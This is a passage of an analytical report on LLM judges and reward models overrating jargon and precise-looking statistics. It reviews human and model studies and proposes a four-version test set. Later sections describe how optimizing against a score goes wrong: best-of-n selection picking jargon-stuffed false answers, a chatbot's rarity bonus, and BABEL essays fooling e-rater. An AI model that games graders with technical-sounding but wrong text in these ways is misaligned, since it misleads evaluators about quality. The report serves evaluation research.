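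A stronger test would show the same pairs to specialists and laypeople and tell the judge which group it was choosing for. If the judge's skew stayed near 50 percent for both groups, its choices would not be adapting to the reader. If its skew rose and fell with the human skew, using jargon as a cue would be reasonable. Reporting technical and everyday questions separately would help for the same reason.

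The test also did not verify that the rewrites were accurate. GPT-4o could have introduced a mistake while adding or removing terms, and the volunteers chose the answer they preferred without having to check any facts. Some disagreements might therefore reflect an error that only the judge or only the volunteers noticed. Testing whether judges accept false statistics or other errors in technical language requires pairs with known mistakes.

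Sample size is a smaller concern for the main comparison. With 91 usable pairs, a rough 95 percent interval for the gap between the reward models' skew and the majority's is 13 to 40 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But the sample is too small to show which subjects or kinds of terms cause the problem.

### Tests on newer judges

All seven judges in the original test are old by the standards of late 2026. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest newer test. It covers "concreteness", defined as specific details, including numbers and complex terminology. The researchers started with pairs in which people had preferred one answer. They then had an LLM remove concrete details from the preferred answer and add them to the other, aiming to keep the quality of each answer the same. They measured the share of the judges' initially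 correct choices that became wrong after this change.

| Judge | Type | Correct choices that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | General LLM | 1.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General LLM | 1.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 7.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Reward model | 18.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 38.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | General LLM | 45.5% |
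| Auto-J-13B | LLM trained as a judge | 75.1% |

The successor to Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, the model Bharadwaj and colleagues had tested, made fewer than half as many of these errors. Ordinary accuracy would not have revealed the difference, since both versions chose correctly in about 80 percent of the unaltered pairs. Zhou and colleagues attribute the strong results of the newer Skywork models to larger and better-curated preference data.

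Claude and Kimi may still prefer jargon despite their low rates. In this test, added terminology had to outweigh a real difference in quality, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues compared versions of the same answer, where a slight preference can decide the result. Zhou and colleagues also discarded altered pairs if another LLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, no longer preferred the better answer. This removed pairs that the changes had spoiled, but probably also some in which the added details were especially persuasive. Because the changes combined numbers with terminology, the test can't distinguish a preference for jargon from a preference for apparent precision.

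*OffsetBias* (2024) tested concreteness earlier, with only 14 pairs, each judged twice. Accuracy ranged from 14.3 percent for PandaLM, an LLM trained as a judge, to 92.9 percent for GPT-4o. A small Llama 3 model got 15 of the 28 judgments right at first, 26 after training on a base dataset, and all 28 after training that included data designed to counter bias. As in the experiment by He and colleagues, most of the improvement came without the targeted data.

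## Testing whether technical presentation hides errors

A judge that prefers jargon when the content stays the same might still reject a technical answer that is wrong. *Trust, but Don't Verify*, by Pradhan and Goley at Amazon, tested six language models on texts with known errors in more than a million trials. The models weighed conflicting sources instead of grading answers, but both tasks involve deciding how far to trust a text.

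### Four sources, six presentations

In each trial, a model reads a workplace message thread in which a senior colleague, an outside institution, a third party and an analyst on the team each estimate the same number. The model then gives its own best estimate. Depending on the scenario, the number is a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign or the prevalence of a disease in a county.

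The analyst's message comes in six versions. The table shows them for customer retention, which the analyst puts at 75 percent.

| Version | What the message gives besides the estimate |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | Only that the figure comes from the analyst's model |
| Sound methods | 18 months of sales data, 2,400 accounts and a standard statistical correction |
| Sound methods, valid statistics | The same methods and a 95 percent confidence interval of 72 to 78 percent |
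| Sound methods, impossible statistics | The same methods, an interval of 74.97 to 75.03 percent and a p-value of 0.0000001 |
| Wrong-field jargon | 2,400 accounts and a "heteroskedasticity adjustment" against a "cohort baseline" |
| Wrong-field jargon, with a statistic | The same jargon and an R² of 0.89 |

The wrong-field jargon consists of real statistical terms, but the procedure doesn't suit the task of estimating a retention rate.

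The source preference index (SPI) measures how far the analyst pulls the model's estimate away from the other sources:

$$\text{SPI} = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c},$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's estimate, $a$ is the analyst's figure and $c$ is the average of the other three. An index of 0 means that the model went with the others, and an index of 1 means that it adopted the analyst's figure. In one trial, the analyst reported 49 percent and the others 85, 82 and 80, so $c$ was 82.3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted in its reasoning that the analyst's interval looked suspicious, then settled on an estimate of 52 to 55 percent. An estimate of 55 gives (55 − 82.3)/(49 − 82.3), or 0.82, so the analyst won most of the argument.

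### Why the statistics are impossible

A confidence interval shows how precisely a sample determines a figure. With 2,400 accounts and 75 percent retention, a 95 percent interval should extend by about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{2400}} = 0.017$$

on each side, giving 73.3 to 76.7 percent. That is about 3.5 percentage points wide. The impossible interval is 0.06 points wide, nearly 60 times narrower, and would require about 8 million accounts.

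The other two flaws are harder to see. The advertising analyst reports a p-value of 0.00003 from an experiment in 14 regions. There are 3,432 ways to choose seven of the 14 regions, so a permutation test, which compares the actual choice with all the alternatives, cannot give a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. The disease analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater and clinical data, although measurement error limits the correlation to about 0.75.

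### What the models trusted

When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, sound methods and valid statistics raised the average index by 0.45 over the bare claim. By comparison, disclosing conflicts of interest changed it by only 0.02. Describing the methods accounted for much of the increase, and the statistics added to it. Impossible statistics kept about 74 percent of that added pull:

$$\frac{\text{SPI}_{\text{impossible}} - \text{SPI}_{\text{methods only}}}{\text{SPI}_{\text{valid}} - \text{SPI}_{\text{methods only}}} \approx 0.74.$$

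For instance, if the methods alone gave an index of 0.40 and valid statistics raised it to 0.50, impossible statistics would raise it to about 0.47. A careful reader would give the impossible statistics no credit and might trust the analyst less because of them.

The average hides large differences between scenarios. Pradhan and Goley also report the analyst's share of the total influence on a model's estimate, which would be 25 percent if all four sources counted equally. The table shows this share averaged over the six models.

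| Analyst's message | Retention | Advertising | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | 23% | 39% | 37% |
| Wrong-field jargon, with or without a statistic | 29–31% | 37–41% | 47–50% |
| Sound methods | 42% | 64% | 65% |
| Sound methods, valid statistics | 60% | 77% | 74% |
| Sound methods, impossible statistics | 47% | 79% | 79% |

In the retention scenario, where the flaw is most obvious, the impossible interval gave the analyst less than a third of the extra influence that a valid one did. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it no extra influence. In the other two scenarios, impossible statistics were slightly more persuasive than valid ones. These results include trials in which some sources agreed with the analyst, so they aren't directly comparable with the 74 percent. But they suggest that models partly discount obvious errors while still giving extra weight to claims with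 subtle ones.

The models could often find the errors when they saw only the analyst's message and were asked to review its statistics. They identified the impossible interval in 95 to 100 percent of reviews. Five of the six identified the impossible correlation in 75 to 97 percent, while GPT-5.4 did so in 20 percent. They identified the p-value error in only 0 to 23 percent. Missing it is partly excusable, because the message never mentions a permutation test and other tests can give smaller values.

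The disease scenario is therefore the clearest evidence that models fail to use what they know. Claude Opus 4.5 identified the impossible correlation in 96 percent of reviews but questioned it in fewer than 2 percent of threads. Sonnet questioned the retention interval in 29 percent of threads, more often than any other model, but still endorsed the analyst in about half of those.

A model's estimate can drift towards a precise number even if the model doesn't find the number's source credible. To test this explanation, Pradhan and Goley asked the models to name the most credible source without making an estimate. The models chose the lone analyst in 76 to 100 percent of trials when the analyst cited impossible statistics, but in only 7 to 36 percent when the analyst made the bare claim. The numbers therefore made the analyst seem more credible to the models.

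All six models are older than the strongest models of late 2026, and every thread had the same basic structure, so the size of the effect could be different for newer models or threads with other structures.

### Warnings also lower trust in valid figures

Pradhan and Goley tried three additions to the prompt. Telling the models to think critically about all sources had no meaningful effect. Telling them to verify that the statistics were consistent lowered every model's index for impossible statistics, but it also lowered the index for valid statistics. The third addition was a checklist of flaws to look for, including precision too great for the sample size. The table shows the index without a warning and with the checklist.

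| Model | Impossible, no warning | Valid, no warning | Impossible, checklist | Valid, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

The checklist widened the gap between trust in valid statistics and trust in impossible ones for all six models, so Pradhan and Goley's conclusion that warnings cause blanket scepticism is too strong. The checklist did lower the first three models' trust in valid statistics, by 0.30 in Sonnet's case, which is a serious drawback, but it lowered their trust in impossible statistics by more. For OLMo and Qwen, the gap widened even though the checklist raised trust in both. An evaluator rarely knows in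 advance which flaws to list, so even this partial improvement may be hard to obtain.

Checking one claim at a time doesn't fully solve the problem either. When the models reviewed each message on its own, they criticised every valid message too. An evaluator who uses such reviews should require the model to name a specific flaw, and then check whether that flaw is real.

### Jargon from the wrong field

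On average, wrong-field jargon gave the analyst almost no extra influence. The disease scenario is a partial exception, where the jargon raised the analyst's share of influence by 10 to 13 points over the bare claim, compared with 28 points for sound methods. OLMo is another exception. When asked which source was most credible, it named the analyst in 78 percent of trials with wrong-field jargon and a statistic, compared with 9 percent with the bare claim. The other models named the analyst in 26 to 37 percent of trials with the same jargon and statistic.

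A count of technical terms would not have predicted which messages persuaded the models. In the retention scenario, technical terms made up 15 percent of the words in the wrong-field version and 7 percent in the version with sound methods and valid statistics, but the second version was far more persuasive. In the disease scenario, the persuasive version had more technical terms.

Pradhan and Goley looked for the same pattern inside two of the models, Qwen3 and OLMo. They trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to distinguish sound methods from wrong-field jargon in one scenario and tested it on the others. The probe's AUC was 0.83 for Qwen and 0.92 for OLMo (chance is 0.5). A classifier given only the density of jargon scored 0.33, because the relationship between density and soundness reversed between scenarios. After they removed the part of the internal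 activity associated with density, the probe's AUC was 0.93 for Qwen and 0.89 for OLMo.

A second probe, meant to distinguish valid from impossible statistics, scored close to chance (0.52 and 0.56) when the models read the whole thread, although a similar probe worked well when they read the message alone. The models thus had a general internal signal for whether the methods sounded right, but no comparable signal for whether the numbers were possible. This suggests that the models are vulnerable to appropriate technical style and precise numbers, not to rare words in general. Random jargon may not fool such a model, but an answer by someone who knows how experts write could.

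### How people respond to jargon

People also overrate technical language, though mostly in particular circumstances. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants. The first three compared explanations of unfamiliar phenomena, such as why some candy gives off light when crushed. Circular explanations only restated the phenomenon, minimal ones gave part of the mechanism, and complete ones gave every main step. In each experiment, about 735 people rated how satisfying the explanations were on a scale from 1 to 7.

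| Explanation | Rating without jargon | Change when jargon is added | Change when jargon replaces plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 2.81 | +0.68 | +0.40 |
| Minimal | 3.91 | -0.02 | -0.31 |
| Complete | 4.40 | -0.08 | -0.39 |

Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying. Their ratings rose by 0.68, a little under 0.4 standard deviations, but stayed below those of the minimal explanations. Jargon also usually made explanations harder to understand, whatever their quality.

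Cruz and Lombrozo attribute the increase to readers assuming that an unfamiliar term supplies what a circular explanation leaves out. Without the term, readers notice the gap. Readers' ratings of how many gaps each explanation had were consistent with this account. Invented words also produced the increase, so readers weren't learning anything from the terms. One mock social media post from the experiments, quoted in Horizons' *Specialist jargon hides trivialities*, attributes the light to crushing "candy plotens", which don't exist.

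When participants tried to write their own explanation, the advantage of jargon roughly halved. A follow-up question about the mechanism also reduced it. None of these experiments tested whether similar exercises would help an LLM judge.

Because the circular explanations were empty rather than false, these results apply more to the vague, jargon-filled answer about ice than to the technical but wrong one. Lombrozo also cautions that jargon is often a good cue to expertise, so readers who rely on it are not necessarily foolish.

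### The neuroscience and equation experiments

Earlier experiments added irrelevant brain science to explanations of human behaviour. *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008) used 18 psychological phenomena, including the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation for this is that people have trouble taking another person's point of view. The bad one merely restates that they misjudge what others know. Each explanation also had a version that mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe.

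All three groups rated the good explanations higher than the bad ones on average. Adding brain science raised the ratings of bad explanations among the 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students, but not among the 48 experts, who rated good explanations lower when they contained it.

A later meta-analysis of 60 experiments confirmed that neuroscience text has a small effect on laypeople. The average was about a quarter of a standard deviation, though there were signs that it was inflated because null results went unpublished. Brain images had less effect. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated an earlier experiment on images ten times with nearly 2,000 people. When they combined their results with the original data, the effect was about 0.07 points on a four-point scale.

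Researchers agree less about whether the neuroscience text helps only bad explanations. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) found in one experiment that irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of both good and circular explanations. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, also found no sign that explanation quality changed the effect. In their preregistered online study of 430 people, neuroscience raised ratings mainly among those with less expertise.

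The classroom data show how much the results can depend on one example. Over more than a decade, 887 students rated explanations of the curse of knowledge on a scale from -2 to 2. Adding neuroscience made the good explanation less convincing, lowering its average rating from 0.83 to 0.28. The rating of the bad explanation barely changed, from -0.04 to 0.07. In the online study, ratings varied about as much between phenomena as between good and bad explanations.

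Jargon may not be the main cause of the neuroscience effect. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) found that terms such as "fMRI imaging" had no more effect than plain references to "brain scans". They also found that people preferred longer explanations.

In a 2012 experiment by Eriksson, which Pradhan and Goley cite, a meaningless equation made research seem better to non-experts. This single experiment deserves less weight than the neuroscience literature, though Cruz and Lombrozo think formulas could work much as jargon does.

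### A test set with four versions

To test a judge for this weakness, an evaluator needs to vary an answer's truth and wording separately. Each test item is a question with four answers, one true and one false in plain wording, and the same two in technical wording. The following invented item asks why salt melts ice on roads.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Rock salt makes water freeze at a lower temperature, which melts ice even below 0 °C. | Rock salt gives off heat as it dissolves in water, which melts ice even below 0 °C. |
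| Technical | Sodium chloride causes freezing-point depression in the aqueous phase, which melts ice even below 0 °C. | Sodium chloride undergoes exothermic dissolution in the aqueous phase, which melts ice even below 0 °C. |

Both false answers contain the same error, since rock salt absorbs a little heat as it dissolves. The judge sees each answer in a separate call and decides whether it is correct. If $A$ is the share of answers that the judge accepts, then

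$$\text{error hiding} = (A_{\text{true, plain}} - A_{\text{false, plain}}) - (A_{\text{true, technical}} - A_{\text{false, technical}}).$$

This measures how much worse the judge becomes at telling true from false when the wording is technical. Two hypothetical judges show why all four versions are needed.

| Judge | True, plain | False, plain | True, technical | False, technical | Error hiding |
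|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 92% | 45% | 23 points |
| B | 75% | 10% | 90% | 25% | 0 points |

Both judges accept more false answers when the wording is technical. Judge B's acceptance rate is 15 points higher for technical answers, whether true or false, so it is too lenient with that style but distinguishes true from false equally well in both styles. Judge A has trouble detecting the errors. An evaluator who tested only false answers could not tell these two problems apart.

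The plain false answers also show whether the judge can catch the error at all. If it accepts the plain version, its acceptance of the technical one is not evidence that technical wording hid the error. It is therefore useful to report results separately for the items whose errors the judge caught in plain wording.

The message-thread experiment suggests that a judge can catch an error in a single answer but miss it in a comparison. The test should therefore also include pairs, especially ones that set a true plain answer against a false technical one. Pairs with a true technical answer and a false plain one serve as a control. If the judge chooses the false answer in 35 percent of the first kind of pair and 10 percent of the control pairs, technical wording is probably misleading it.

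Several additions would make the test more informative:

- A third wording could use jargon from the wrong field, to separate a weakness for fitting technical style from a weakness for rare words.
- Some true and false answers could include figures, with both possible and impossible precision.
- A circular answer, in plain and technical wording, would test for the effect that Cruz and Lombrozo found in people.

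A specialist should check that every rewrite keeps the original claim, and the plain and technical versions should be similar in length. If people take the test for comparison, each person should see only one version of an item, since seeing two would reveal the error.

The set needs many items from different subjects because ratings varied so much between phenomena in the study by Väth and colleagues. With 200 items, a rise in accepted errors from 20 to 30 percent would have a margin of error of about 8 points. With 50 items, it would be about 17 points, too wide to distinguish that rise from chance.

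## What happens when text is optimized for the score

Most of the evidence so far comes from texts that nobody wrote or selected to get a high score. Once a developer uses a score to pick answers or train a model, or writers learn what raises it, the texts change, and a score that passed every check on ordinary text can fail to measure quality.

Suppose a model writes four answers to why bread dough rises. A program then uses best-of-n selection, with n = 4, to keep the answer with the largest share of terms from an invented baking-chemistry list.

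| Answer | Listed terms | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Yeast eats sugar in the dough and gives off gas, which makes bubbles. | 0% | Yes |
| Flour soaks up water overnight and swells like a sponge. | 0% | No |
| Yeast ferments sugars into carbon dioxide, which the gluten network traps. | 36% | Yes |
| Enzymatic proteolysis of glutenin polymers liberates gaseous nitrogen, inducing alveolar expansion. | 64% | No |

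The program keeps the last answer, which is false. Without it, the program would have kept the third, the best explanation of the four. So one extreme answer is enough to spoil the choice, and a larger pool of answers is more likely to contain one.

To see how quickly this happens, suppose the model writes three types of answer.

| Type | Share of all answers | Jargon per answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
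| Plain | 60% | 5% | 50% |
| Technical | 39% | 15% | 80% |
| Stuffed with jargon | 1% | 35% | 20% |

On ordinary output, jargon is a modestly useful sign, with a correlation of 0.22 with correctness. Someone who checked 100 random answers would see about one stuffed answer and would probably ignore it. But a stuffed answer wins every pool it appears in, and a plain one wins only if the whole pool is plain. The accuracy of the winner is therefore

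$$0.5 \times 0.6^n + 0.8\,(0.99^n - 0.6^n) + 0.2\,(1 - 0.99^n).$$

| Answers per pool | Average jargon of winner | Winner is stuffed | Winner is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% | 61% |
| 4 | 14% | 4% | 74% |
| 16 | 18% | 15% | 71% |
| 64 | 24% | 47% | 52% |
| 256 | 33% | 92% | 25% |

A developer who tested the score with four answers per pool would see a real improvement and might reasonably try 64. The average jargon rises with each row of the table, so the developer couldn't tell from the score alone that accuracy had started to fall.

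Selection can only choose among answers the model already writes, but training can make answers stuffed with the features the score rewards go from rare to usual. This is roughly what happened to the legal model that Sahoo and Shenk rewarded for citations, legal terms and length.

### A chatbot with a bonus for rare words

See and colleagues put pressure on a specificity score while their chatbot was choosing its words. The chatbot builds a reply one word at a time and ranks each possible next word $w$ by

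$$\text{score}(y, w) = \text{score}(y) + \log P(w \mid y, x) + \lambda \, \text{NIDF}(w),$$

where $x$ is the conversation, $y$ is the reply so far, $\lambda$ is the weight of the bonus and NIDF is the word's rarity on its usual scale from 0 to 1.

Because the bonus is added to a log-probability, it multiplies the word's probability by $e^{\lambda\,\text{NIDF}(w)}$. A weight of 4 multiplies the rarest word's probability by about 55 relative to the most common word's. A weight of 10 raises that factor to about 22,000, enough to put almost any rare word ahead of a sensible one.

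The table shows replies to one message, in which the user mentions studying law.

| Weight | Mean NIDF of reply | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| -5 | 0.6% | "Oh" |
| 0 | 17.1% | "That sounds like a lot of fun!" |
| 3 | 18.3% | The same remark, followed by a question about how long the user has been studying |
| 7 | 38.5% | "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test" |
| 10 | 71.9% | "Oh wow! Merna jean isa paino yi hao hui bu acara sya gila" |

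The reply at weight 3 is the best of these, though its NIDF is barely higher than that of the reply with no bonus. The two replies with much higher scores are nonsense.

See and colleagues then had more than 100 crowd workers chat with each version of the chatbot for six turns and rate it on scales from 1 to 4. All the versions below also had a penalty for repeating themselves.

| Weight | Mean NIDF, all replies | Engaging | Interesting | Fluent | Makes sense |
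|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.177 | 2.82 | 2.84 | 3.53 | 3.58 |
| 4 | 0.212 | 2.96 | 2.94 | 3.45 | 3.54 |
| 6 | 0.255 | 2.91 | 2.93 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| 8 | 0.404 | 2.39 | 2.49 | 2.54 | 2.87 |

A weight of 4 made the chatbot most engaging, though slightly less fluent and sensible. Each rating has an uncertainty of about 0.1, so the changes at weight 4 could partly be noise, but the collapse at weight 8 is far too large to be noise. Weight 4 also brought mean NIDF to 0.212, the same as in the human replies, which suggests aiming for the human level instead of maximizing the score.

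In a separate test, workers saw two conversations and chose the more interesting chatbot. They preferred the version with a weight of 6 to the one with no bonus in 84.1 percent of about 300 comparisons, often because it gave more information. The version with a weight of 4 won 75.5 percent of its comparisons. A developer who relied on this question alone would probably choose 6, although workers who talked to that version found it made less sense.

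The same thing happened with a bonus for words related to the user's last message, which is closer to measuring whether a reply is specific to the conversation. When asked about going out for coffee, the chatbot with the largest bonus shown replied "Not often, usually with drinks, espresso, latte, tea, etc." None of the bonus weights that See and colleagues tested with people did better than no bonus.

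Training the chatbot to write at a requested level of NIDF was safer than using the bonus. At the highest level tested with people, the trained version had a mean NIDF of 0.246 and a sense rating of 3.51, compared with 0.255 and 3.41 for the bonus version. It had learned from human replies what specific language looks like, so it was less likely to produce strings of rare words. But its gains in interest were also smaller, and it won only 56.2 percent of its comparisons.

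### Essays written for a machine grader

People can also write for a score. Automated essay grading has relied on proxies since the 1960s, when its pioneer Ellis Page suggested measuring a student's diction by the share of words missing from a list of common ones. Half a century later, E-rater, a grading program from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), similarly measured lexical complexity by how rare and long an essay's words were.

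Les Perelman of MIT and three undergraduates built the BABEL generator in 2014 to show how little essay-scoring programs depend on meaning. It takes up to three keywords and produces a grammatical-looking essay full of long, rare words. One essay contained the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

*The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) reports that BABEL essays got high scores from all four grading programs Perelman's group could access. On a paid practice site for the GRE, a graduate admissions test, e-rater gave 38 essays scores between 4 and 6 out of 6, and 16 of them got a 6. E-rater gave credit for length as well as ornate vocabulary, and 14 of those 16 essays had between 950 and 999 words, close to the site's limit.

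The test makers replied in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). They generated 106,239 BABEL essays and found that the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5, which confirmed the weakness. The 2016 version scored them somewhat lower, but still much higher than they deserved.

They then trained a classifier to recognise BABEL essays from the same features that e-rater uses for grading. It made no mistakes on 41,260 test essays. On 434,656 essays from real tests, it flagged 90 according to the paper's table (the abstract gives 76, which is the count for one of the five tasks). Human graders had given all but one of the flagged essays a score of 1 or lower.

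The features that earned BABEL essays high scores from e-rater could also be used to detect them. E-rater adds up its features with fixed weights, so an essay with an absurd amount of rare vocabulary earns more credit for vocabulary. The classifier could learn that no real student writes like that. On the vocabulary feature, the values for BABEL essays and real essays didn't overlap at all.

Perelman objects that the classifier addresses a problem that doesn't arise, because students can't run BABEL during an exam. They can memorise long words and pad their paragraphs, he argues, and the classifier would almost certainly miss that. Cahill and colleagues agree that students are unlikely to produce nonsense as extreme as BABEL's. They cite an earlier ETS experiment that replaced up to 5 percent of an essay's words with longer, rarer synonyms and left 80 to 90 percent of scores unchanged. Perelman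 replies that 5 percent is only ten words in a 200-word essay.

BABEL proves that e-rater could give top marks to meaningless text. It is much weaker evidence of how far a real student could raise a score. On the GRE, a human also grades each essay, and if the two scores disagree, a second human's score replaces e-rater's. A BABEL essay would therefore fail. Moderate padding could still raise a student's result, because when the two scores are close, e-rater's counts for half of it.

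There is some indirect evidence of coaching. ETS researchers found that e-rater scored essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human graders did. They suggested that memorised passages might be one reason, but didn't test this.

Independent tests of this kind have also become harder to do. Perelman writes in *BABEL Generator* that ETS later refused further access unless it could review publications and remove references to its product.

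### When elaborate prose becomes cheap

A language cue can also lose its value without anyone targeting a particular program. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained how an action that takes effort can reveal ability. If the action is easier for able people, they are more likely to do it, so observers can learn something from who does it. If it becomes almost effortless for everyone, observers learn very little.

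In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) found this pattern on Freelancer.com, where people apply for short coding jobs. They had an LLM measure how closely each written proposal addressed the job. Before LLMs were common, a proposal one standard deviation more customized improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Customization also predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After LLMs spread, employers gave customization far less weight, and it no longer predicted completion.

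Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site with a score much closer to those in this report. Their tailoring score measured how similar the TF-IDF weights of the words in each cover letter were to those in the job post. In April 2023 the site gave many workers a tool that wrote a tailored letter with one click. Using it raised the score by 1.31 standard deviations, and workers who had written the least tailored letters before gained most from access to it.

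After the tool became available, the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52 percent. It fell even for letters written without the tool, since employers couldn't tell the difference. Employers relied more on workers' track records, which probably makes it harder for newcomers to find work. GPT-4 had come out a month before the tool, so the tool may not explain the whole decline.

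It is less clear how much harm this did. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation of a market where proposals reveal nothing, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion in the first five months, but these overall figures could stay the same even if employers hired different people.

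Scientific writing has also become easier to produce. Liang et al. (2025) estimate that LLMs had modified up to 22 percent of the text in computer science papers by September 2024. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) finds a marked rise in the lexical complexity of abstracts in 2024, which widened the gap between them and news and online conversation.

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined whether complex writing is still associated with good research. They used the Flesch formula, which combines sentence length and syllables per word, to measure the complexity of preprints posted since 2023. Their rough measure of quality was whether a journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024.

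More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of LLM use, but with a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. This reversal appeared in all three preprint collections and in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024.

The data can't show that LLMs caused this result. The researchers detected LLM use from abstracts alone and would have missed authors who edited the output heavily. Authors with weaker papers may also have used LLMs more. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), which covers 69,209 articles in health informatics, concludes that LLM-assisted writing is not simply a sign of lower quality.

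### The ICLR reviewers and the fixed LLM

If papers with elaborate vocabulary stop getting higher scores, either the reviewers or the papers may have changed. Zheng tried to separate these explanations by comparing 124,615 human reviews of ICLR papers with 81,850 LLM reviews. People wrote their reviews each year from 2018 to 2025, while the LLM reviews of papers from those same years all came from one model family and one prompt in early 2025.

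The LLM's standards therefore couldn't drift from year to year. If $\Delta\beta$ is the change in how strongly a feature predicts the score, the reasoning is

$$\Delta\beta_{\text{human}} = \text{change in papers} + \text{change in reviewers}, \qquad \Delta\beta_{\text{LLM}} = \text{change in papers}.$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves the change in reviewers. The LLM doesn't have to be a good reviewer for this to work, but changes in the papers must affect both kinds of review similarly.

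Zheng separates long words into general vocabulary and field jargon, and the next table gives the coefficient for each. A coefficient of 0.10 means that an abstract that was one standard deviation higher on the feature scored 0.10 standard deviations higher, with abstract length and the other features held fixed.

| Year | General vocabulary, humans | General vocabulary, LLM | Field jargon, humans | Field jargon, LLM |
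|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.142 | 0.080 | 0.085 | 0.047 |
| 2019 | 0.081 | 0.077 | 0.083 | 0.001 |
| 2020 | 0.018 | 0.101 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| 2021 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.044 | 0.037 |
| 2022 | 0.080 | 0.113 | 0.059 | 0.012 |
| 2023 | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.050 | 0.003 |
| 2024 | 0.024 | 0.063 | 0.002 | 0.020 |
| 2025 | -0.015 | 0.082 | -0.013 | 0.018 |

The human coefficient for general vocabulary fell from 0.142 to -0.015, while the LLM's began and ended near 0.08. Field jargon also stopped predicting higher human scores, but it had never strongly predicted higher LLM scores. By 2023–2025, the LLM therefore still gave higher scores to ornate general prose, but at most slightly higher scores to text with technical terms.

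The change was less clear-cut than the comparison of 2018 with 2025 suggests. Only 922 papers had human ratings in 2018, and the coefficient for that year has a standard error of 0.039, so pooling years is more reliable. In 2018–2020, an abstract at the 90th percentile for general vocabulary was associated with a human score 0.075 standard deviations higher than a typical abstract's. In 2023–2025, the difference was 0.002. For the LLM's scores, the differences were 0.109 and 0.094.

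Zheng also ran the analysis on 40 random word lists, and none showed as large a decline as the real list. Reviewers continued to give slightly higher scores to abstracts with varied sentence lengths, a feature the LLM ignored, so they had not lost interest in every feature of style.

Zheng's explanation is that reviewers discounted elaborate prose because it had become easy to produce. The overall trend fits, but LLM prose can't explain two early dips in the human coefficient. It had already dropped to 0.018 in 2020, before recovering, and it was low again in 2023, although authors had written that year's papers before ChatGPT came out. A simple change in taste would also look the same in these data.

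The results of Kusumegi and colleagues suggest another possibility. In 2024, complex writing may still have gone with higher scores for human-written papers but with lower scores for LLM-assisted ones, so that the two effects roughly cancelled out. Reviewers might have scored the LLM-assisted papers lower because the work behind the polished prose was weak, without having changed their view of such prose. The LLM reviewer might have missed those weaknesses.

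The evidence has other limits. The measurements cover abstracts from one conference, whereas the LLM read whole papers, often in revised versions. The LLM may also have seen the older papers in training. The main comparison does not control for the number of authors, although larger teams tended to use more elaborate vocabulary.

*What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) linked clearer writing to acceptance at ICLR. But when Zheng tested readability on abstracts and accounted for team size, none of the readability measures still predicted acceptance.

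The effects are also small. All the measured features of the abstract together explained about 2 percent of the variation in human scores in 2018 and 0.2 percent in 2025. But a judge's small preference for a feature can matter a great deal once authors or models write to satisfy it, because a rewrite can push that feature much further than ordinary papers do.

### Warning signs and safeguards

The clearest warning sign is a score that keeps rising while correctness stays flat or falls. To see it, a developer has to measure correctness at several levels of optimization, such as pools of 1, 4, 16 and 64 answers, or at several points during training. In the invented example, testing only with pools of 4 would not have revealed the problem.

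It is better to check the winners than a random sample of all answers. In that example, 100 random answers contain about one stuffed answer, while 100 winners from pools of 64 contain about 47. If 200 winners are checked at each pool size, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of 6 or 7 points, which is small enough to detect a fall from 74 to 52 percent but not one from 74 to 71.

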